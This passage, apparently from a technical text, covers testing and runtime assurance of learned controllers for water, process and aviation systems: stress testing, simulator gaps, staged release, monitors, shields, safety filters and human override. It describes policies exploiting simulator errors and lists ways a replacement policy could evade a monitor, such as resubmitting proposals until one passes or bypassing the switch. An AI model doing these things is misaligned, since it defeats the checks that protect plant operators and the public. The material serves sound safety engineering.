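Here R_E is a fixed bonus and d measures how far the run was from failing, such as how far above 30% the tank's lowest level was. The last line subtracts points for unlikely disturbances. If a large fire has a chance of one in 2,000, using it subtracts 7.6 points, while a stuck sensor with a chance of one in 500 subtracts 6.2. An adversary that can empty the tank with a stuck sensor alone will learn not to use the fire, so the testers see the more likely failure. If the bonus is too small, the adversary will score best by leaving the system alone.

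Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The adversary searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. It needed to control only the simulator's random numbers and did not need access to the software's internal state. A water company could therefore stress-test a vendor's policy without seeing its weights.

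A variant of stress testing runs two systems side by side and looks for scenarios in which one fails and the other does not. It is well suited to checking a retrained policy for failures that the old one avoided. Neither stress testing nor this variant estimates how often failures happen, and a search that finds no failures does not show that there are none. Stress testing is most useful before importance sampling, when it can help testers choose which conditions to sample more often.

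### Standard disturbances and the qualification process

The Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP) offers a fixed set of tests instead of a search. Senczyszyn and Havens, who developed RL-STPA, and their colleagues presented it in 2025 as a V-shaped process with seven steps:

1. Set the requirements for the AI.
2. Build the algorithm and the simulation.
3. Write the reward, the costs and the safety requirements.
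4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the candidates and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the system and use it, which generates new requirements.

The fifth step applies the same kinds of disturbance as RL-STPA, such as sensor noise and wind. The main metrics are the success rate and whether the policy stays within its safety limits. Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the process on the simulated drone whose success rate fell to 55% in heavy wind. When it met a new type of obstacle, the drone still succeeded in 90% of runs but violated its minimum separation.

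*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) added statistical bounds on robustness and an analysis of how failures happen, and tested a self-landing drone. Without suitable training, combined disturbances increased failure rates by up to 60%. A company that copies these tests should report absolute rates, because a 5% failure rate that rises "by 60%" could become 8%, or 65% if the figure means percentage points.

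Fixed disturbances make it easy to compare policies and to repeat a test after retraining. Test results under them don't show how often the drone will fail in use, since that also depends on the weather. If heavy wind affects 1% of flights, a 45% failure rate in heavy wind adds about one failure per 220 flights. If heavy wind affects 20% of flights, the same rate adds about one per 11. Developers who train against the published disturbances may also produce a policy that handles those and little else, so the testers should keep some disturbances unpublished.

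### The simulator gap

All these methods estimate failure rates in the simulator. Engineers can measure the difference between the simulator and the plant, called the simulator gap, at several scales. They can compare a single predicted step with the logs, but small errors add up. If a simulator overestimates the tank's level by 0.1 percentage points every 15 minutes, the error in any one step is small, but after a day the estimate is 9.6 points too high, nearly the whole margin between the 40% and 30% limits.

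A more direct measure compares outcomes in simulation with outcomes in the field. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that safety claims from simulation need formal reasoning about how simulated and real test results correspond, and give an example for self-driving cars. For the pump, engineers could run the same policy for 100 days in the plant and replay each day in the simulator. The dangerous cases are days when the policy passes in the simulator but fails in the plant. If there are none, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the share of such days. Running the simulator alone for millions more days would not lower that bound.

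OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports how a policy trained entirely in simulation performed both in simulation and on a real robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. The policy's median score was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand.

That policy was trained with *domain randomisation*, in which developers vary the simulator's settings during training, such as friction and the weight of the block. The policy has to work across the whole range because it has no way to identify which settings are in use. A policy trained without randomisation had a median score of zero on the real hand. Randomisation thus raised performance from almost no success to some, but most of the gap remained. For the pump, developers might vary the delivery from 120 to 150 cubic metres an hour so that the policy can handle wear.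 This policy would keep the tank fuller than a new pump requires, which would increase the electricity bill.

Randomising a simulator's settings, such as water demand or pipe friction, cannot correct a mistake in its equations, because every version contains the same mistake. Training also tends to produce policies that exploit any mistake that increases their reward. Suppose the simulator models a pump at half speed as delivering half the water for an eighth of the power. Each cubic metre would then take a quarter of the energy, so the policy learns to run the pump at half speed all night. But a real pump at half speed produces only a quarter of its full-speed pressure, which may be too little to lift any water to a tank on a hill.

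This error would not appear in the logs if the operators never ran the pump that slowly. Engineers should list the states and actions that the trained policy uses most and check which of them the logs cover. For the missing ones, a short supervised experiment, such as an hour at half speed with a full tank, is more useful than another million simulated days. Engineers should also look for a fault in the simulator when a policy scores surprisingly well.

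### From the simulator to full use

Because no single kind of test is enough, companies usually release a controller in stages, each with more of the real world in it.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The policy | Rare failures, within the model | Errors in the model |
| Hardware in the loop | The policy and the control equipment | Delays, rounding errors, wrongly scaled signals | Errors in the model of the plant |
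| Shadow running | Everything except the policy's control | Implausible outputs, missing data, disagreements with the existing controller | The effects of the policy's own actions |
| Limited authority | Everything, within narrow limits | Those effects, near familiar conditions | Conditions outside the limits |
| Full use | Everything | Common failures | Rare failures |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing generally runs at the speed of the real equipment, so a year of testing supplies only 8,760 hours. This makes it a poor way to estimate failure rates, though it is useful for finding faults in the installation.

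In shadow running, the policy receives live data and selects actions, but they are not carried out. This is safe and inexpensive, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose the existing controller keeps a tank above 60% full. At 62%, the shadow policy proposes to wait for cheap electricity. The existing controller refills the tank anyway, so an hour later the level is 64% and the policy again proposes to wait. Each proposal looks reasonable. In control, the same policy would have waited all evening and let the tank fall to 35%, but this drop doesn't appear in the shadow log because the existing controller kept refilling the tank.

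*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the reverse of this problem in self-driving cars. If a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show the braking was necessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it, and the estimate depends on their model. The paper also shows that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

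*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate from one controller's logs how another would have performed. A basic version uses the same weighting as importance sampling. If b(a|s) is the probability that the old controller chose action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would, and Gᵢ is the outcome of logged day i, then the estimated average outcome under the new policy is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right) G_i$$

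Evaluators can estimate a new controller's performance from the old controller's logs by giving more weight to days on which the old controller happened to act as the new one would have. This works only if the old controller sometimes took the actions the new one would take. A conventional controller always does the same thing in the same state, so its logs contain no information about a policy that would do something else.

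Even random variation in the logged decisions helps little when the sequence is long. If the old controller had chosen between two pump speeds by tossing a coin every 15 minutes, its choices would match a given policy for a whole day about once in 10²⁹ days. But if the company tosses a coin once a night to choose between two refill targets, both within safe limits, about half of the nights provide data on each target. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for a few large decisions. For long sequences, analysts usually have to fit a model to the logs and run the policy in it, and that model, like any simulator, can differ from the real system.

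Giving the policy limited control provides the first direct evidence of what its own actions lead to. The Chinese data centre limited how many cooling units the policy controlled. A water company could let the policy control the pump only at night, or only while the tank is above 55%. Relaxing these limits exposes the policy to new conditions, so success above 55% is weak evidence of what it will do at 45%.

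Reliability researchers use the term "confidence bootstrapping" for using early operation to justify later operation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports an argument that this practice is inevitable for self-driving cars, along with a method that uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each step. As a rough guide, Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that, for a 90% chance of completing the next stage without a failure, the stage should last no more than a ninth as long as the failure-free operation so far. After 900 hours without a failure, the next stage should last at most 100 hours.

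This guide holds only if the conditions stay the same, and a 10% chance of failure is acceptable only if a failure is harmless. The level switch and the second pump must therefore be installed and tested before the policy first controls the real pump. A retrained policy has to go through the stages again, but the simulated tests may take only a night, and comparing it with last year's policy can show where to look first.

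## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Staged release limits the damage a new policy can do at first, but rare failures may still appear after it has full control. Runtime assurance means checking the policy while it runs. A monitor tracks the plant's state, and if the plant gets too close to a limit, a switch transfers control to a fallback controller that engineers understand well. A separate protection system in a chemical plant works similarly but usually stops the process, whereas a fallback controller can often keep it running.

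### From sensor to switch

The arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture of 1998. A complex, high-performance controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple, reliable one takes over when necessary. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Lui Sha, one of the architecture's inventors, later called this "using simplicity to control complexity". Zheng and colleagues now propose the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

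ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269 for short, turns the idea into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. The untrusted part can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code nobody can inspect, or even a human pilot. Around it the designer builds four trusted parts. Take a process tank that overflows at 10 metres, with a learned controller operating its inlet valve:

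- The *input manager* checks the sensor data. It rejects a level of 14 metres, or a jump of two metres in one second.
- The *safety monitor* compares the accepted level with a threshold below the limit.
- The *recovery function* is the fallback, here a program that closes the valve.
- The *switch* connects either the policy or the fallback to the valve, and never both.

The monitor can check the policy's commands, their effects, or both. Checking only the effects requires no knowledge of the policy. For example, the monitor on a cargo drone at the German Aerospace Center checks the drone's position and ends the flight if the drone leaves its approved area, before it can reach a town.

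The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the policy would otherwise have needed. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if a failure of the policy could be catastrophic, the parts that bound its behavior need level A. Assuring these parts is still much less work than assuring the policy, because comparing a value with a threshold takes a few lines of code that a reviewer can read.

The designer also has to work out where the protection applies:

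$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

The first bracket contains every condition in which at least one fallback works, and the second contains every condition in which at least one monitor can detect trouble. F3269 allows the system to operate only in conditions that are in both. In the town's water supply, a battery-powered level monitor works during a power cut but an electric second pump does not, so the company would have to add a diesel pump or stop using the policy then.

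### When the fallback must take over

Suppose the level in the process tank can rise by at most 0.02 metres per second, the monitor checks it every second, and the valve takes 30 seconds to close. The level can therefore keep rising for up to 31 seconds after the last check that found nothing wrong. With r for the fastest rise, Δt for the time between checks and e for the largest sensor error, control must pass to the fallback at

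$$\ell_{\text{switch}} = \ell_{\max} - r\,(\Delta t + t_{\text{close}}) - e = 10 - 0.02 \times (1 + 30) - 0 = 9.38 \text{ m}$$

If engineers ignored the one-second interval between checks, they would set the threshold at 9.40 metres, and the tank could overflow by two centimetres. Sensor errors change the threshold much more than this interval does.

| Sensor | Switching level |
|---|---|
| Accurate and immediate | 9.38 m |
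| Reads up to 5 cm too low | 9.33 m |
| Reading arrives 10 seconds late | 9.18 m |
| Reads up to 30 cm too low | 9.08 m |
| Can stick at an old reading | No level is safe without another sensor |

Random noise also causes needless switches. If the policy holds the tank at 9.30 metres and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a reading will cross 9.38 metres about three times a day. Averaging the last ten readings would nearly eliminate these false alarms. But the average can lag 9 centimetres behind a fast rise, so the threshold would have to drop to 9.29 metres, which is below the tank's normal level under the policy.

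The calculation treats the valve as fully open until it shuts. If the flow instead falls steadily as the valve closes, the tank gains only 0.3 metres in those 30 seconds, and the fallback can wait until the level reaches 9.68 metres, which is 30 centimetres higher. The company should use this higher threshold only if it has tested the valve under full flow.

A command can also become unsafe after the monitor has approved it. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an AI planner that decides to restart a conveyor just before an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. In their experiments, a check against a copy of the plant's state always left a gap, missing pauses that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command. The gap closed only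 when the controller that held the original state checked and carried out the command in the same cycle.

One version of their scheme also refused commands if an operator had paused and restarted the line in the meantime. The scope of this protection can be too wide. When any change in the plant cancelled a pending command, unrelated updates blocked up to 100% of valid commands. A gap of a tenth of a second matters a great deal to someone with a hand in the conveyor, but hardly matters for the process tank, where the level rises only 2 millimetres in that time.

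### Shields

A *shield* blocks any action that would break a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Suppose the town's tank must never fall below 40%, and its pump has to stay off for 30 minutes after each stop so that the motor can cool. With a step every 15 minutes, the rule is

$$\square(\ell \ge 40)\ \wedge\ \square(\text{stop} \Rightarrow \text{off} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{off})$$

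where □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next step". At 43%, stopping the pump breaks neither half of the rule straight away. But if the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank loses 5 percentage points in the next 30 minutes and falls to 38% while the pump cannot restart. The shield therefore has to block a stop at any level below 45%.

Engineers can find such traps in advance by working backwards. They start with all the states that satisfy the rule now, and remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to another state on the list:

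$$W_0 = \text{Safe}, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \exists a\ \forall w\ \ f(s,a,w) \in W_i \,\}$$

Here f gives the next state after action a and demand w. Each state must record the tank level and how long the pump has been off. The first pass removes the state "40.5% full, with the pump off for another 15 minutes", because the tank will be at 38% by the next step. Stopping the pump at 43% leads to that state, so the shield blocks that action. Engineers repeat the passes until a pass removes no more states. The shield then permits only actions that keep the plant in one of the remaining states, whatever the demand.

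The policy can choose any permitted action. But the method needs a finite list of states, so it suits a controller with a few coarse inputs much better than one with 103 measurements. It also relies on the maximum demand the engineers entered.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps a barrier condition true. Let b(x) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates used in proofs. The filter solves

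$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - \pi(x) \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot b(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

Here π(x) is the action the policy chose, u* is the action the plant receives, and ḃ is the margin's rate of change. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit gets stricter as the margin gets smaller. The constant α sets how late the filter starts to act.

In the process tank, b is 10 minus the level ℓ, and u is how fast the inflow raises the level. The condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − ℓ). With α at 0.02 per second, the filter doesn't change the policy's commands below 9 metres. It limits the rise to 0.01 metres per second at 9.5 metres and 0.002 metres per second at 9.9 metres. The level rises more slowly as it approaches 10 metres, without the sudden shutdown that the Simplex rule causes at 9.38 metres.

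This works only if the valve can follow the filter's commands. If the flow is proportional to the valve's opening, an α of 0.02 never requires more than 60% of the valve's top closing speed. With an α of 0.1, the filter would not act until the water reached 9.8 metres. Even if the valve then closed at full speed, the water would rise another 0.3 metres and the tank would overflow. Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition, so a filter still needs a fallback.

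"Smallest" refers to the size of the change, not its consequences. If a policy sets both a pump speed and a chemical dose, a 5% change in the dose may matter more than a 20% change in the speed, so the designers have to weight the two changes accordingly.

### Effects on training and performance

Developers can use a shield or filter during training, after it, or both. During training, it prevents dangerous experiments, which makes practice on real equipment more feasible. But the policy may come to depend on it. In the process tank, a policy that always requests full inflow gets the same result as a careful one, because the filter corrects it near the top. Training then doesn't favor the careful policy, and if the company later removes or loosens the filter, the tank overflows. A small penalty for each correction discourages this dependence, but if the penalty is too large, the policy keeps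 the tank level far below the limit and wastes capacity.

When developers add a filter only after training, its corrections take the plant into situations that the policy never encountered in training, where the policy may choose poorly. Developers should test the policy and filter together and report how often the filter intervenes. If it changes 30% of the actions, developers can learn little about how the plant will behave from tests of the policy alone.

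Learned control can still be beneficial under limits of this kind. The cooling policy that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested saved energy under such limits, although the published savings don't show how much more it would have saved without them.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-established runtime monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in September 2014. It is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

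Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, F-16s had no ground-collision accidents in more than eight years after installation. This can only refer to aircraft that already had the system, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, when the programme had just begun.

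A count of Auto GCAS saves depends on what would have happened without the system, which is often hard to know. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a fairly clear case, in which a trainee passed out under high g-forces and the system flew the recovery. The US Navy now plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

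The designers of Auto GCAS set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots who experience constant false alarms will turn the system off and lose its protection. In a report for the FAA, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note that private pilots often ignore or disable existing warning systems for this reason.

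A monitor can avoid needless interference by waiting until only a drastic manoeuvre will work. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires, among other things, that at least one control reach its maximum before the aircraft passes closest to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too early. Waiting this long leaves little room for error in the predicted path or the map.

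Under the principle of "do no harm", Auto GCAS switches itself off if it cannot verify its sensor data, such as which way up the aircraft is, because pulling "up" while upside down flies the aircraft into the ground. A steam cut-off in a chemical plant should usually close the valve when its data is doubtful, because closing it by mistake only interrupts production. Engineers have to decide for each fallback whether doubtful data should trigger it or disable it.

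LeClair and colleagues also tested a version for small civil aircraft, using NASA software that follows the F3269 pattern. Small aircraft can't climb as steeply as fighters, so this version has to choose between a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. In 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, it avoided the terrain in recreations of real accidents and rarely interfered, but the team found critical deficiencies in the software. American private aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, so 61 hours is too little flying to tell whether the system would lower that rate.

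Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can prevent deaths when nobody has verified the main controller. It is weaker evidence for learned controllers. Pilots try to stay clear of the ground, so they seldom trigger the system, but a policy rewarded for using its margin may operate right beside the threshold. Auto GCAS also deals with terrain, which is fixed, while a controller for a water system has to deal with changing demand.

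### Replacing the policy behind the monitor

F3269 is meant to let designers upgrade the untrusted part after certification with little further approval. If the safety argument rests entirely on the monitor and fallback, a water company could retrain its policy every spring without repeating it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this is valid and shows that one common way of building a monitor fails.

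Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5% of the time. The old policy makes one proposal per step. Its replacement makes another whenever the monitor rejects one. If all the proposals are dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one within ten tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

and within 50 tries it is 92%. The monitor has not changed, but the safety argument no longer holds.

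Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of actions it will allow before it considers any proposal. The relevant risk is then the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action. They prove that keeping this chance low is both necessary and sufficient to limit how often the plant receives an unsafe proposal, whatever policy makes the proposals. With a sound fallback and no way around the switch, the chance of breaking the safety limit over a whole period satisfies

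$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Γ is the chance that the plant's true state ever leaves the range of possible states that the monitor computes. The term ε_t is the chance that, at step t, the monitor allows an action that is unsafe for at least one state in that range. The term η covers errors in the design analysis, including the analysis of the fallback. None of the three terms depends on the policy.

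A fixed rule such as "close the valve at 9.38 metres" makes every ε_t zero if its calculation is right. A monitor that relies on random simulations always leaves some error at each step, and even an error of one in a million adds about 3.5% over a year of 15-minute steps.

| What must hold | How a new policy could undermine it |
|---|---|
| The monitor certifies the whole set of allowed actions. | It keeps submitting proposals until a dangerous one passes. |
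| Every command goes through the switch. | It changes a pump setting over the maintenance network. |
| The monitor does not rely on unchecked information from the policy. | It reports high confidence, and the monitor skips a check. |
| The fallback is reliable enough however often the plant needs it. | It runs close to the limit and triggers the fallback every day. |

The last condition is easy to miss. Wan and colleagues say that a poor policy reduces performance but not safety, because it only triggers the fallback more often. That follows in their model because η must cover the worst possible policy. Real fallbacks sometimes fail when needed, and in the pressure-vessel example, ten times as many demands on the same protection made a burst ten times as likely. A company must therefore design the fallback for near-constant use or check the demand rate after every retraining. A company can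 realistically replace the policy freely for the process tank, where the valve can close every hour if necessary, but not for a vessel whose cut-off was designed for one demand in ten years.

### When two situations look the same

The monitor's knowledge of the plant sets a limit that no cleverer rule can overcome. Suppose the town's level sensor reads 80%. The tank may really be 80% full, in which case stopping the pump is fine, or the sensor may have stuck while the level fell to 35%, in which case stopping it is dangerous. Wan and colleagues prove that

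$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here ᾱ is the chance of allowing the stop when the tank is low and stopping is dangerous, β is the chance of refusing it when the tank is full and stopping is harmless, and δ measures how well the available data separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the stuck sensor is the only evidence, δ is 0, so a monitor that allows the stop 95% of the time when the tank is full must also allow it at least 95% of the time when the tank is low. If a flow meter raised δ to 0.6, a monitor with the same β would still allow the stop at least 35% of the time when the tank is low.

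The company can avoid the problem by adding a second sensor that does not fail from the same cause. It can also restrict the policy to actions that are safe in both cases. For example, running the pump is right if the tank is at 35%, and if the tank is at 80%, the pump takes at least 80 minutes to fill it. If no action is safe in both cases, the fallback has to take over, and it must not depend on the same sensor.

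A monitor that combines many sensors should not apply the confidence level of each measurement to the whole set. If each of 13 independent measurements has a 95% chance of lying within its stated range, the chance that all of them do is only 51%, so at least one will fall outside its range about half the time.

Some monitors estimate the probability of harm and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one misses dangers. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft that approaches a runway and locates ground vehicles only through its cameras. The paper's monitor learns a range of possible models from simulations and uses the one that gives the highest risk. With the same amount of data, it was safer and more accurate than monitors that learned directly from observations.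 Even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because the camera data may not match the vehicles' true positions.

### Unfamiliar conditions

The switching level of 9.38 metres is based on a maximum rise of 0.02 metres per second. Suppose work elsewhere in the plant increases the supply pressure, and the level rises at 0.03 metres per second. The monitor would still act at 9.38 metres as designed, but the level would reach 10.31 metres by the time the valve closed.

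A detector for unfamiliar conditions might catch the change earlier. The simplest kind compares each measurement with its range in the training data, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. High water demand is normal in July, for example, but during a January freeze it may mean a burst main. A better detector predicts the next reading from the current ones and raises an alarm when its predictions are persistently wrong.

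With 2 centimetres of random error in each reading, the monitor needs about ten seconds of data to establish that the level is rising persistently faster than expected, and the level climbs nearly 30 centimetres in that time. At the higher rate, the fallback has to start by the time the level reaches 9.07 metres. Detecting the faster rise therefore helps only if the pressure increases while the level is below about 8.8 metres. A restrictor in the pipe that physically prevents a faster flow would be more dependable.

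Slow changes can take much longer to detect. Suppose the town's tank develops a leak that drains a quarter of a percentage point every 15 minutes, while prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of half a point. An alarm set to sound when the average error exceeds three of its standard deviations would have only an even chance of sounding after nine hours, by which time the leak has drained 9% of the tank. A plain low-level alarm might well sound first. Detectors of unfamiliar conditions are a useful addition to fixed limits on the level but a poor replacement for them.

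### Failures of the fallback and the switch

A fallback that never runs can fail without anyone noticing. For example, its settings may refer to a pump that has since been replaced. Before Auto GCAS entered service, a 2010 test project flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. A water company could let the fallback run the pump one night a week, but a year of 52 successful nights would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on no more than about one night in 18. Some of these trials should start near the switching threshold, because a fallback that works when the tank is half full may not work when it is almost empty.

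Control can also switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. If the process tank's policy regains control at 9.37 metres and immediately opens the valve, the level can cross the threshold again within a second. The usual remedy is to return control only at a lower level, such as 9.0 metres, which leaves at least 19 seconds before the next switch. After three switches in an hour, the company could also keep the fallback in control until a person finds the cause. F3269 only recommends that designers prevent frequent switching and keep false alarms acceptably rare, although either problem could lead operators to disable the monitor.

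When a system has several monitors, two may require opposite actions. For example, a pump may need to run because the tank is low but stop because its motor is overheating. F3269 requires a fixed way to choose between the fallbacks and suggests picking the one with the least risky outcome. For the pump, the less risky action depends on whether there is a fire in the town, which neither monitor measures.

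Some harm does not show up in any monitored variable. A policy that keeps the town's tank nearly full satisfies every limit on the level, but if it adds only a little fresh water each day, the rest may stand long enough for the disinfectant to decay. The water could then become unsafe to drink without triggering the level monitor. Retraining can make this more likely, because if the policy can no longer save money by running the tank low, training will favor other ways to save. After each retraining, engineers should therefore compare variables the monitor does not check, such as water age, pressure surges and pump starts, with their values under the previous policy.

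## Human override: authority, time and skill

A monitor can react only to the variables it measures, so companies also rely on people to step in when something else goes wrong. An override works only if somebody notices the problem, understands it, has the authority to act, has a control that works, has enough time, and can then do the job by hand. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the override succeeds only 74% of the time. For it to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to hold more than 98% of the time.

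Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to give operators a way to override the system, but only the employer can give them the authority to use it. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after the explosion at Britain's Buncefield oil depot, tells companies to be cautious about relying on an alarm if the operator may have to consult a supervisor before acting.

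### The time budget

An override prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The clock starts when the fault begins, even if the alarm sounds later, and t_act includes the time the plant takes to respond.

Take a power grid that suddenly loses a power station supplying 5% of its demand. The remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency f falls from its normal 50 hertz at a rate of

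$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{P} = -\frac{50}{2 \times 4}\times 0.05 \approx -0.31 \text{ hertz per second}$$

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP/P is the missing share of power. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the whole demand, in this case four. If relays are set to start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz, the first disconnections come after 3.2 seconds. Automatic reserves can slow or stop the fall, but an operator who needs two seconds to look up and ten to work out what has happened is too late to prevent them.

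People can therefore govern a learned controller for this job only by setting limits in advance, such as how much power it may add or remove in one step. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, similarly argued that in conventional automation, failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

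Other problems on the same grid develop more slowly. An overloaded line might take 15 minutes to overheat and sag. An operator who needs one minute to notice, five to diagnose, three to decide and two to act finishes in 11 minutes, if only one line is overloaded.

Even when a decision unfolds over days, people may not have time to correct it. Suppose a policy sends a shelter's insulin to the wrong town, and the shelter has enough left for 36 hours. Relief staff need two hours to investigate, four to arrange a replacement and ten to deliver it. If shelters report their stocks every 12 hours, the replacement arrives within 28 hours. If they report once a day, it can take 40 hours, which is too long. More frequent reports would solve the problem, as would having someone check the load before the lorry leaves.

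Average response times are misleading. If operators take ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes, and harm occurs after 12 minutes, they will be late about a quarter of the time. To be late only one time in ten, they would need nearly 14 minutes.

Companies can give operators more time to step in by keeping a larger margin. The 40% limit for the town's tank was based on the pump running throughout a two-hour fire. If the policy stops the pump and an operator takes 20 minutes to restart it, the tank loses another 5 percentage points, so it has to be 45% full when the fire starts. If the operator is on call at home and takes an hour, it has to be 55% full. A company that cuts its night shift therefore has to make the policy keep more water in the tank.

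| Situation | Time before harm | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The grid loses a power station. | 3 seconds | Set limits beforehand |
| The process tank starts to fill at full speed from 9.30 metres. | 35 seconds, of which the valve needs 30 to close | Set limits beforehand |
| A power line overloads. | 15 minutes | Intervene, if few lines overload at once |
| The policy stops the town's pump during a fire, with the tank 45% full. | 20 minutes | Intervene, if somebody is on duty |
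| A policy misdirects a shelter's insulin. | 36 hours, of which delivery takes 10 | Approve the load beforehand, or correct it later |

### Watching a controller that usually works

An operator with plenty of time to override a controller may still lack the skill. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the work they understand and leave operators the tasks that could not be automated. Operators then lose the daily practice that would prepare them for those tasks. Manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

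Monitoring is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators who run a plant by hand carry a mental picture of where the process is heading. Bainbridge reports that some come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has to act without that picture. A learned controller makes this harder because it may hand over the plant in a state that people have never managed. For example, operators who always kept a town's water tank above 60% full have no experience of running it at 42% on a hot July evening.

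A good controller can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks, the controller may pump more, and the level will look normal until the pump can no longer keep up. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should monitor the plant for unusual changes and fail obviously.

The best-known attempt to measure the trade-off pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1, across 16 experiments) and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34, across nine). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation, though the results varied between experiments.

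The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual takeover, but the second figure is weak evidence because only two of the experiments measured takeover. The results suggest that a policy which recommends a pump speed may leave operators less prepared to take over than a display that forecasts the tank level.

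Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that nearly all the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. They found little sign of the trade-off across the four experiments that used other participants and a fifth of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. In their own experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation improved as the plant's procedures became more automated.

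Their objection is a good reason not to apply the pooled figures to a control room, but it doesn't show that professionals take over well. Only one of the five experiments measured manual takeover, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers. A water company cannot tell from this literature whether its own operators would take over well, and would have to test them.

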